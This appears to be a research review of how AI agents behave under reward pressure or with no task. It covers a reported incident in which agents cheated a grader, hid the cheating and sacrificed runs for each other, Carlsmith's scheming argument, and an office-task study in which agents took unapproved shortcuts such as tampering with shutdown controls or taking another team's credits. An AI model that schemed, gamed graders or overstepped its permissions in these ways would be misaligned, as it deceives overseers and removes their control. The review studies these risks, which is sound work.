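Expecting to fail may have left the volunteers with nothing to lose, but it gave them no reason to help. Many had little budget left or believed that they were already "poisoned". In one experiment, the agent that gave permission made it conditional on accepting "permadeath", the permanent loss of the volunteer's target. The volunteer reasoned that the grader might reject its run even if it later succeeded, and went ahead. An agent that cared only about its score would be indifferent between helping and doing nothing if it were certain to fail. If it had even a 1% chance of passing, it would use its remaining budget to try to pass.

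Another possibility is that training rewarded agents as a team. Suppose five agents each receive the sum of all five scores as their reward, where a pass is worth 1. One agent has a 30% chance of passing. It can run an experiment that will end its own run but raise each of the other four agents' chances by 10 percentage points. The experiment lowers its own expected score by 0.3 and raises the others' combined expected score by 0.4, so training on the team's total would reinforce the sacrifice. An agent trained this way might then make similar sacrifices in a test where every agent had its own score.

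OpenAI has rewarded agents as a team before, in the system it built to play the video game Dota 2. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI confirmed that it trained its models to collaborate, but did not explain how it divided the reward. It also had Wijk and colleagues remove some details of how it trained the main model. Team rewards are therefore a plausible explanation, but outsiders cannot check it.

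Training could also lead agents to sacrifice their own scores without teaching them to weigh the group's interests. If training rewarded helpers for their coordinator's result, they might simply learn to do what other agents asked. They would have had no score of their own to lose in training, so they would not have learned that obeying could lower it. If this explanation is right, agents should make sacrifices when others instruct or pressure them to, whereas agents that had learned to value the team's total should make them when they expect the team to benefit.

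In the incident, EARLY gave in to pressure from other agents, while another agent withdrew its own experiment on the grader after weighing the risk against the benefit.

A more philosophical explanation is that the agents were mostly copies of one model. If copies reason alike, an agent that decides to help can expect the others to decide the same, and they all do better than if none had helped. An agent could therefore decide to help while caring only about its own score.

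An experiment in *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) bears on this idea. Two models played a game for 20 rounds. In each round, both received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A player got back only 0.8 of every point it contributed, so it would earn the most by keeping everything if its opponent chose independently. If the opponent was an exact copy that was sure to make the same choice, a player would earn the most by contributing everything, because both would then finish the round with 16 points instead of 10.

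The researchers told models that they were playing either another AI agent or themselves. In the two-player games, the opponent was always a different model, so the second statement was false. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed, on average, when it was told it was playing itself.

| Model | First version, both told to value collective welfare | First version, both told to be selfish | Reworded version, both told to value mutual benefit | Reworded version, both told to be selfish |
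|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The selfish players in the first version behaved as the argument about copies predicts. But the effect almost vanished when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models who they were playing and stopped asking for their reasoning. The argument also doesn't explain why players that valued collective welfare contributed less to a copy.

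When four real copies of a model played together, telling them so often raised contributions, but not reliably among selfish players. Selfish Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more, selfish Sonnet 4 showed no significant change, and selfish Llama 4 began to hold back earlier. Telling models they face themselves therefore does not dependably make them cooperate. However, these are older models playing for points, so the results cannot rule out such reasoning in the Hugging Face agents.

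The argument also has trouble explaining sacrifice. An agent that does not yet know who will have to give up score to run an experiment might gain from a general practice of volunteering. Once it is chosen, its copies' willingness to volunteer can no longer rescue its score, so it would need some other reason to honour the practice. The reasons that Wijk and colleagues quote are about fairness, obedience and the value of the result to many others, and they do not mention copies choosing alike.

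A looser version of this idea doesn't require the calculation. Training adjusts the model that all copies share, so an agent may never learn to distinguish clearly between its own work and another copy's. That would make it natural for the founder of the message board to pass its research to a newcomer with more budget. But the agents that hesitated to give up their own runs did make that distinction.

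The remaining answer is that the agents had simply learned to help. Human text is full of people helping their colleagues, and companies train models to be helpful. But the agents did not warn the people at OpenAI or Hugging Face, although they could have, and this is hard to reconcile with a general concern for others. It is consistent with a narrower tendency to help agents that work with them and ask for help, which is close to what OpenAI's collaboration training rewarded.

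This is the best of the four explanations for the sacrifices, and the belief that a run was already lost explains why some agents would give up so much. It also explains why agents helped without being asked, which obedience does not. It doesn't fully replace reward-seeking as an explanation, because the projects that agents made sacrifices for were all attempts to get passes from a grader. The tendency may have come from team rewards. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same group tasks, rewarding one for its own results and the other for the team's, and then offer both the chance to give up a run that they expected to pass.

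## What do agents do when little or nothing is asked of them?

An agent's task obviously explains most of what it does, so some researchers have taken the task away, reasoning that whatever the agent still does may show what it favours. People who spend every free afternoon fishing probably like fishing, but the same inference is less secure for an AI agent, partly because a model computes only when software runs it on some text. Anyone who wants to watch an idle agent therefore has to keep restarting it and give it something to read each time.

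An agent faces low demand when it has no task, has finished its task, cannot proceed with it, or has a much larger budget than the task needs. In the first two cases, the agent has nothing left to pass or fail. A blocked agent still has a task to complete, so activity that looks aimless may be a roundabout attempt to get unstuck. A large budget gives the agent no new aim but allows extra activity. Most of the experiments so far concern agents with no task.

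The best-known early anecdote doesn't fit neatly into any of these conditions. In October 2024, Anthropic was recording demonstrations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet operating a computer when the model stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic presented this as amusing, and people have retold it as a sign of boredom. But the model was in the middle of a task, and a single anecdote isn't enough to tell whether it was bored or clicked on the wrong thing.

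### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models as agents, three times each, without giving them a task. Their instructions included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run had ten cycles, in which the agent could reason, store and search memories, and message a human operator, who answered but did not start conversations. The agent ended each cycle with a note to itself, and the software immediately began the next cycle with that note and the earlier history as input. The agent could not run code or act on anything outside the experiment.

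Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents carried out projects, some ran experiments on themselves, and some reflected on their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Reflection on its nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

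The projects could be elaborate. One o3 agent worked on algorithms based on ant colonies and proposed "negative pheromones", which would steer simulated ants away from bad routes. It worked through the mathematics of a two-route example and wrote a simulation in Python. Since it could not run the program, it checked the code by reasoning through it and found four bugs.

A Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own behavior. It forecast that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability, but it started by rereading its notes. It declared the forecast false and switched to predicting broader kinds of action. A Claude Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship, and moved on to theories of consciousness. When the operator questioned a connection it had drawn to Gödel's theorems,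 the agent turned to more scientific subjects, and the operator's remark about being mortal led it to think about finitude.

No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep going after its session ended. The agents had few ways to gain power, but any of them could have asked the operator for more tools, so this is mild evidence against a general drive to acquire resources.

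Three of the six models each followed a single pattern in all three of their runs. If the model made no difference and each run fell into a pattern at the overall rates (7, 4 and 7 out of 18), a given model would have three matching runs about 13% of the time, and at least three of the six models would do so about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the sample is small and Szeider drew up the categories after seeing the runs. Szeider also ran the models with very little randomness in their choice of words, which makes repeated runs of one model more alike. Yet Grok 4 still produced all three patterns with randomness set as low as possible.

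Szeider concludes that models have stable tendencies of their own, which could help developers predict what an agent will do when its instructions are unclear or something has gone wrong. Szeider takes the behaviour of GPT-5 and o3 as a sign that training gave them a strong bias towards completing tasks and delivering products. Szeider thinks the introspective writing most plausibly came from training on human text, and does not conclude that any agent was conscious or really knew itself.

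A further test supports this caution. Szeider had each model read the run histories and rate how much experience the agent had, from 1 to 10. The same history could score from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it. GPT-5 and o3 rated themselves at 1, while Gemini and Claude Sonnet rated themselves at 8.3.

### Thirty hours on an island

Szeider's agents could only think, write and send messages. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated body and objects to handle. They placed 13 agents, each running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a small island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents saw the island as a list of objects and positions, and could walk, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. Nobody assigned them a goal. Every hour for 30 hours, the software put the objects back and started a new session,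 but each agent kept its notes. The researchers call this kind of agent Eko.

The agents climbed, built towers and tested the island's physics. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. After it threw the ring into the sea, it laid out a heart of cubes as a memorial. Another drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat. A third put eight cubes around a structure it called a cathedral and tried to hop all the way around without touching the ground.

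Cloos and colleagues compare this behaviour with classical accounts of play. They look for rules the player invents, activities repeated with variations, make-believe, and goals pursued for their own sake. Nothing on the island has a payoff, so almost any goal an agent pursues there would meet the last criterion. The best evidence for that criterion is an agent that set itself a juggling record of 50 catches, then reviewed its actions and realised that the cubes had never been in flight. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, although it had nothing to gain from being honest.

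The researchers then gave the agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had the same model and instructions but no notes from the island.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No time on the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
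| Throw a block onto the highest point from the ground | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

The agents had learned through their notes, since the model itself did not change. The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, it built two towers on average instead of six, and its scores on the other tasks stayed about the same. Six agents also found that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the researchers did not know their simulator allowed.

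Notes could also make an agent perform worse. One agent had recorded that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers once the researchers removed this false belief.

False beliefs also make it harder to infer preferences from free activity. The agent that drew a figure every session never climbed a hill, but this does not show that it preferred drawing, because it had written in its notes, incorrectly, that jumping was useless and climbing "a dead end". All 13 agents ran on the same model and started in the same place, so the differences between them came from chance and from what each had written down, and are not evidence that each agent had its own tastes.

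The agents' learning also doesn't show why they experimented. The empty notes file came with guidance to record tested techniques and mark untested ideas as hypotheses, so an agent that ran experiments and wrote up the results was partly following instructions.

The agents often signalled that they had finished, and each time the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The researchers introduced the hourly restarts because agents in long sessions became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Some agents still rested, answering the automatic message with a single full stop. The 30 hours therefore probably overstate how active Claude would be if software didn't keep telling it to continue.

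Cloos and colleagues claim only that the behaviour has the outward features of play. They leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything and do not identify what inside the model produced the behaviour. They argue that the agents were not just replaying memorised examples, because the island was new to them and they learned from it. This is right, but it does not rule out role-play, since an agent playing the part of a curious explorer would also have to respond to a new place and learn from it.

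### Agents that mostly read

Other models do much less when free to choose what to do. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or fairly old, folders of invented public records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. The records included work the agents could do, such as reviews awaiting a decision and figures that did not match. Each of the 1,800 runs lasted up to 50 turns and used one of three open prompts: "Do what you want", a suggestion to explore and decide what to do, or a statement that the agent had no assigned task.

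The agents looked at the records in 97% of these runs, but in 80% they wrote no file and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. Much of this activity was repetition. Across the whole experiment, which also included runs with a set task, agents spent 27% of all turns rereading files. When the researchers asked for a short summary of the files, agents produced something in 86% of runs, though in half of those runs they never opened the records they were supposed to summarise.

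Some agents counted as inactive might have preferred to ask for instructions. In 32% of the open-ended runs, an agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to contact anyone. Kozachek and Srivastava also note that agents that respond to events would look less active in folders where nothing happens.

Claude Sonnet 4 was used in both this experiment and Szeider's, so the two can be roughly compared. In Szeider's runs, it experimented on itself or reflected on its nature every time. In this experiment, given public records, it typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped. Szeider's agents had only their own notes and an operator to work with, so they had little to write about except ideas and themselves. The patterns Szeider found are therefore better evidence of how models respond to that situation than of what they would do whenever they are idle.

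### Two copies in conversation

Another way to remove the task is to let two copies of a model talk to each other. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic tried this with Claude. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model, the conversations drifted towards profuse gratitude and increasingly abstract spiritual language. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points.

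Lopez-Sola and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven other models. Each conversation had 60 messages and opened with "Hello!", and both copies received the same prompt, which left them free to explore and set no task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The drift therefore occurs in some, but not all, models from Anthropic and other companies. One caveat is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged which conversations had reached the state.

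*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that when a model talks to itself, the conversation generally settles into a region recognisable as that model's. The researchers represented each reply's content as a list of numbers and tracked how the numbers changed over the conversation. Different models' conversations started in much the same region and gradually moved apart. In the settings the researchers repeated, a model's conversations ended in a similar region each time.

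A slight tendency could produce an endpoint like spiritual bliss, even though it may look like something the model deeply wants. The two copies have the same leanings, so the tendency can build up as they answer each other. In an invented example, if every reply were 5% warmer than the message before it, the sixtieth reply would be about 19 times as warm as the opening. Nobody would notice a 5% change in a single reply. In an ordinary conversation, the tendency doesn't build up because the user keeps bringing the model back to the subject. Szeider's agents were in a similar loop because each cycle began from the agent's own last note.

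Drifting towards spiritual language did not make the models more dangerous. After these conversations, most of the models that had room to improve gave safe answers to requests for hazardous information noticeably more often. The spiritual content may have contributed little to this change, since a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer.

### Finished tasks, blocked tasks and spare budgets

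Researchers have less evidence about agents that have a task but little useful work to do on it. Some evidence about finished tasks comes from the runs in which Kozachek and Srivastava asked for a summary. In one, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the summary and stopped after three turns. In another, Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, kept rewriting its summary for all 50 turns. The rewriting looks like a failure to recognise that the work is done, and explaining it requires no further motive. The Eko agents often tried to end their turns, which also suggests that a capable agent with nothing left to do will often just stop if the software lets it.

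Agents have behaved much more dramatically when their tasks were blocked, especially in the attack on Hugging Face. But the agents in that attack were still trying to pass their tasks, so what they did is poor evidence of what they would do without a task.

*What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, a set of lecture slides by Szeider (2026), describes an experiment that casts doubt on explaining such behaviour by boredom or frustration, even when an agent reports feeling that way. In 80 runs, four models had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. With every action, the agent rated how unpleasant its situation was from 1 to 7, and the ratings rose as the failures mounted. Half of the agents also had a tool that did nothing except return a sentence saying it had cleared their internal state and restored their balance. After an agent used this tool,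 its rating fell by 1.17 points on average. A tool that only reported normal operation had little effect.

The models may have been writing what fitted the story, or the soothing sentence may have changed some internal state that they reported correctly. Szeider argues that in either case the ratings are unreliable evidence about the task, since they changed while the task stayed the same. An agent's statement that it acted out of boredom would need the same kind of check.

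Some of the Hugging Face agents gave a large budget as a reason for extra work. Wijk and colleagues paraphrase one that considered whether another agent's success would improve its own score. It found no such benefit, but reasoned that helping would be altruistic and that its large budget left room for exploratory research. Another agent decided to build something for its "intellectual value", adding that it might be useful to a peer.

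These remarks are the closest thing in that incident to an agent filling its time. But a large budget explains only why the agent could do the extra work, not why it chose to help a peer rather than check its own work again or stop early. A budget can also make an agent more protective of its run, as it did with EARLY, the agent that hesitated before agreeing to a sacrifice.

Moreover, an agent that refuses to give up on an impossible task has no spare budget, because it can always use more to look for another way to pass. The agent that organised much of the cheating had an unusually large budget and used it on projects that would have helped its own run as well as everyone else's. Researchers could separate the effect of budget from the effect of being stuck by giving agents different budgets on tasks they can easily solve, then counting their actions after they find the answer. If spare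 budget alone leads to surplus activity, agents with larger budgets should do more of it even when nothing blocks them.

### How much comes from the prompt?

The main objection to all the experiments without a task is that their prompts create the behaviour. "Do what you want" is itself an instruction, and an agent trained to follow instructions will look for a goal to pursue. Szeider's prompt went further, describing the agent as designed for continuous exploration and requiring it to choose what to explore, so an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying. Eko's instructions described it as a "naturally curious" and easily bored being living in its world.

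Models' training data also includes many stories about machines that gain their freedom and wonder what they are. A prompt telling a model it is an autonomous agent with no task resembles the opening of such a story, and the model may continue it by playing a role learned from human text. This could explain why models reflect on consciousness, even if they have no lasting interest in the subject outside the story.

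Small changes in a prompt's wording can considerably change what a model does. Kozachek and Srivastava gave Qwen2.5-7B a set of education records and used three different wordings to tell it to do what it wanted with them. Under the original wording, the model wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs. The other two wordings were "Do whatever you would like to do" and "It is entirely up to you what you do", and the figure was 0% for one and 100% for the other. These percentages come from small groups of runs, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. If such a small change can decide whether a model asks for instructions, one run under one prompt is very weak evidence of what it prefers.

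Prompts cannot explain everything, though, because models respond very differently to the same prompt. In Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended runs, the share that produced a file or a self-chosen task ranged from 0% for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, though much of Apertus-8B's output was filler. The models ranked in roughly the same order in other runs in a nearly empty folder, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two rankings (1 would mean an identical order).

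Cloos and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They ran five more Claude agents with a much shorter prompt that didn't describe Eko as curious, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the full description to five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. Both groups did much less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their notes than the Claude agents did.

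So telling an agent that it is curious was neither necessary nor sufficient for Eko's variety. The test is not quite complete, because the shorter prompt kept the notes file and the automatic message to continue. Some of the difference between models may also come from the coding software, since each model ran in its own company's. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the persona produced the play.

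The prompt and the setting probably largely determine which kinds of activity are available to an agent and whether it believes it may start one, while the model's training determines how it responds. GPT-5 may have carried out projects because it favours finished products, because training left it with a habit of producing them, or because it took "do what you want" as a polite request for something useful. Any of these would give the same result in every run, so the results don't show that it has a preference.

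Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by making agents give something up to continue an activity. If an agent on the island had to give up half its remaining time to keep building, it might continue anyway if it were acting out of habit, whereas an agent that favoured building should take the lost time into account. Researchers could also give agents an easy way to stop, without a message urging them to continue, and see which activities they keep doing.

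### What would a reward-seeker do with nothing to gain?

An agent that cares only about its score has no reason to prefer one activity to another when nobody is scoring it. It might stop, act at random or fall back on habits. Eko's inventiveness and Claude's philosophy therefore seem at first to be evidence against pure reward-seeking.

What matters, however, is whether the agent believes that nobody is scoring it. Let p be the probability it gives to a hidden grader, and let s_A and s_B be the scores it would expect for activities A and B. Its expected gain from choosing A over B is

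p × (s_A − s_B).

Suppose the agent thinks a useful report would score 0.8 and an idle drawing 0.3. If p is 0.01, the report is worth only 0.005 more, but an agent that cares only about its score will still write the report every time. It becomes indifferent only when p is zero.

An agent that partly seeks reward, but also values drawing at 0.02 on the same scale, will draw when p, the chance that it is being graded, is below 4% and write the report when p is above that. Removing the task can therefore lead an agent to act on its other drives, but only if the agent is sufficiently sure that nobody is grading it.

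None of these studies established what the agents believed about being watched, but some agents clearly thought someone was watching. Szeider's Claude Opus agent described itself as both "the experiment and the experimenter". In early trials of Eko, before the researchers sealed the agents off properly, some agents read the program that defined their world, found other runs, and worked out that they were in an experiment. They began writing notes about what it was testing. An agent in that position might invent games because it thinks the researchers are looking for inventiveness.

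The behaviour of GPT-5 and o3 in Szeider's study fits reward-seeking slightly better than the philosophy does, because graders usually reward finished products. But it fits a habit of completing tasks just as well. Eko's cancelled juggling record is slight evidence against reward-seeking, since an agent seeking any available score could have kept the 50 catches. However, a score that the agent made up itself may not count as reward at all.

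A better test would use Højmark and colleagues' method of training a model on invented documents. One copy of the model would learn from them that graders review idle sessions and reward useful products, and another would learn that graders reward rest. If both copies then spent their free time the same way, their expectations about graders would be a poor explanation for what they did.

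## Could agents be pursuing goals that nobody has identified?

If reward, habit and the wording of the prompt don't explain what an agent does, it may be pursuing a goal that nobody has noticed. An unknown goal differs from a hidden goal, which the agent acts on and conceals. Either can exist without the other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to conceal their cheating from the grader, but anyone who read their reasoning could see that they wanted to pass. An agent might also favour a certain way of arranging files and do it openly for months before anyone noticed. Other goals are merely unstated. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program also wants the rest of the program to keep working, so an agent that takes care not to break it is pursuing a goal that anyone would recognise, even though nobody wrote it down.

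*Goals Without Authors*, an essay by the AI safety organisation LawZero, uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that designers did not specify. LawZero suggests that models first absorb goals by imitating the writing of people who have them, and that reinforcement learning then makes the models pursue goals more coherently. This is a plausible origin for unplanned goals, but the term is too broad to show that any agent has a goal nobody has identified. One of LawZero's examples is ROME's cryptocurrency mining, for which nobody has established a goal. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 complied with harmful requests only to avoid a threatened consequence. Researchers traced this unplanned behaviour to a conflict with preferences the model had learned in earlier training, so the goal behind it was fairly well understood.

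### Why good performance does not reveal a goal

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether an AI that performs well in training might be doing so to gain power later. Suppose an agent wants people and machines to prove as many theorems as possible over the next century. It knows that it is in training and that low scores will lead to changes in its network. If those changes replaced its goal, fewer theorems would be proved, so the agent does whatever scores well and waits until it has more freedom. An agent that wanted to fill the world with paperclips would do the same for the same reason.

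Both agents would write the same good code as an agent that simply wanted to write good code, so neither their scores nor their work would reveal their goals.

The first of the argument's three premises is that the agent understands its training. This is increasingly safe to assume, because versions of o3 wrote about graders that nobody had mentioned to them.

The second premise, that the agent cares about something beyond the current episode, is less certain. Developers want agents that can work on long projects, and goals don't necessarily have a time limit. But training does not reward an agent for anything that happens after the episode. It will also weaken a long-term goal whenever pursuing that goal reduces reward, until the agent understands its training well enough to deliberately do what is rewarded.

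The third premise is that performing well is a good way to advance the goal. Carlsmith doubts this too, because training continues to change an agent that scores well. He imagines someone who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for a charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them stack better. That person may end up obsessed with bricks, or preferring different charities. Katja Grace pointed out to Carlsmith that once an agent behaves well for strategic reasons, the content of its goal no longer affects its score, so the goal could drift from proving theorems to making paperclips without training correcting it. An agent that foresaw these changes would have less reason to scheme.

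The goal must also survive until the agent, or a successor it has influenced, can escape or take control. Carlsmith considers ways around these difficulties. For example, agents with different goals might agree to share power, or successive models might have such similar goals that an agent doesn't need to protect its own. But some of these require more specific goals, and the argument was persuasive largely because almost any long-term goal was supposed to be enough.

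Carlsmith gave a probability of about 25% that scheming would account for a substantial part of an AI's good performance. The estimate applied to a goal-directed AI, somewhat more capable than people, that developers had trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks. It is a considered guess rather than a measured rate.

### Counting the possible goals

Much of Carlsmith's concern comes from the number of goals that could motivate scheming. An agent that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as the one its developers intended, a close substitute or reward itself, but a schemer can want theorems, paperclips, staples or almost anything else that lasts. On the strict version of this counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer unless something prevents it.

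Carlsmith does not accept the strict version, because it assumes that training picks among individual goals more or less at random. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well eat it even in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Training could overcome even an enormous imbalance in the number of goals. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal that scores well, and each step of training halved that ratio, 100 steps would bring it down to one to one. Large training runs have far more steps than that.

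Training might well favour non-schemers, because a schemer's extra reasoning, such as checking whether its chance to act has come, may reduce its reward. But a schemer could have a simpler goal, which would leave more of the network free for other uses. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is tiny. If a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 complex concepts, then a concept such as honesty takes up about a millionth of the network, and a schemer needs to understand honesty anyway.

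Carlsmith finds a looser version of the argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects both versions by applying the same reasoning to a case with a known answer. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every function that fits the 992 examples gives wrong answers to most of the others. Based on a count of functions, one would expect the network to memorise the examples and fail on new problems, yet networks do learn to solve new problems. The essay attributes the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should be treated as equally likely unless there is a reason to favour one.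 This rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes.

This is a good objection to the strict argument, and it weakens the looser one. But researchers checked the network's answers to new problems to confirm that it had learned to add, and a schemer would also answer ordinary new problems correctly. So the success of neural networks shows that training strongly favours some solutions over others, but not that it disfavours schemers.

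AI Optimists also reject the idea that an agent stores its goal in one place and has separate machinery for pursuing whatever goal is stored there. They think an agent learns many habits that suit particular contexts, and people call the resulting pattern a goal. If that is right, there may be no distinct goals to count. Yet two agents that behave alike in training could still act differently when they meet an opportunity that training never offered. The essay accepts that nobody knows which learned patterns will determine behavior in unfamiliar situations. Counting goals therefore shows that scheming is possible but gives very little idea of how likely it is.

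### Which goals might training produce?

A small experiment shows that training can produce an unplanned goal without any scheming by the network. Researchers trained a network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the corner. They could not have detected this from its training scores, because going to the corner and going to the cheese had always led to the same place.

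*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) uses this experiment in a survey of the goals a future AI might have. The forecast accompanies AI 2027, a scenario about the development of superhuman AI, and concerns a fictional system that can do the work of a research engineer. Kokotajlo and two colleagues, listed as Thomas and Eli, each estimated how likely different kinds of goals were to feature prominently in the system's behaviour. Each person's estimates can add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals.

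| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, such as knowledge or resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The three forecasters' estimates for reward differ by a factor of ten, so their numbers are best read as a sign of uncertainty. Each gave at least a 50% chance to "other goals", a group that includes roles taken from science fiction, conclusions the AI reaches by moral reasoning, and any simple goal that happens to motivate good performance. Kokotajlo gives the main argument against this group, that it's hard to explain why an AI would develop any particular one of these goals.

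The forecasters agreed much more about goals that depend on context. All three gave at least an 80% chance that the system would pursue one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in others. For example, a person might ignore charity at work but jump into a pond to save a child. If agents are similar, a goal might go unidentified because nobody has put them in the circumstances that bring it out.

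### Resources help with almost any goal

An agent collecting passwords or computing power is weak evidence that it has a further goal, because both are useful for almost any task. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek resources, access and their own continued operation.

Suppose an observer thinks an agent wants to finish its task, get a high score or prove theorems, and gives each possibility a probability of one third. If the agent would collect spare passwords 60% of the time under any of these goals, seeing it collect them leaves each probability at one third. Even if an agent that wants to prove theorems would do so only 30% of the time, the probability of that goal falls only to 20%. Because the theory predicts similar behavior under different goals, it is most useful for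 predicting agents whose goals are unknown but is a poor tool for identifying those goals.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often agents take such steps in ordinary-looking office work. It used seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can request an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent must finish some analyses before a virtual machine shuts down, and it can tamper with the shutdown controls. The researchers ran eight versions of each task three times with each of ten models, for a total of 1,680 runs. They scored the runs mainly by checking what had changed on the computer, so the results depended little on what the agents wrote about themselves.

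Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Each row of the table covers 210 runs.

| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but someone is monitoring | 6 |
| Same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical and the prompt adds existential stakes | 3 |
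| Rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it does not help with the task | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure does not work | 37 |

Telling agents that the task was critical did not change the rate, but blocking the official procedure raised it from 1.9% to 17.6%. The researchers reviewed the 86 runs and judged that in 83 of them the agent took a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those, it had tried the official procedure first. This resembles the overreach in the impossible coding tests more than an attempt to gain power.

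The version with a permitted but useless shortcut is the most informative about unknown goals. An agent that valued credits or continued operation for their own sake would have had a reason to take the shortcut, but only one run in 210 ended that way. This is only weak evidence against an independent drive for resources in these models, because the tasks offered little that an agent could use afterwards, and a schemer waiting for a better opportunity would also have left the shortcut alone.

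Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. When the researchers repeated the blocked version of three tasks with the Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Either giving them an approved way to report the obstacle or reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18. If the models had a strong drive to acquire resources, such small changes would probably not have reduced the behavior so much.

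If reinforcement learning steadily taught models to seek power, the tendency should grow during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released versions from many stages of its training. They gave 16 versions the same 76 prompts about matters such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, and another AI model classified whether each answer expressed power-seeking reasoning. The share of answers that did was 25.0% before the model was trained on preferences and then with reinforcement learning. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and ended at 11.8%.

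The decline is evidence against a simple link between reinforcement learning and power-seeking, at least when the rewards are for checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics. The exact rates are less reliable, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also stress that a power-seeking answer does not establish that the model has a power-seeking goal. The low final rate is similarly inconclusive, because a model may stop writing about power without any change in what it would do.

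### Planting a goal and looking for it

Researchers can test how well they detect hidden goals by training a model to have one. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an "auditing game" in which they trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

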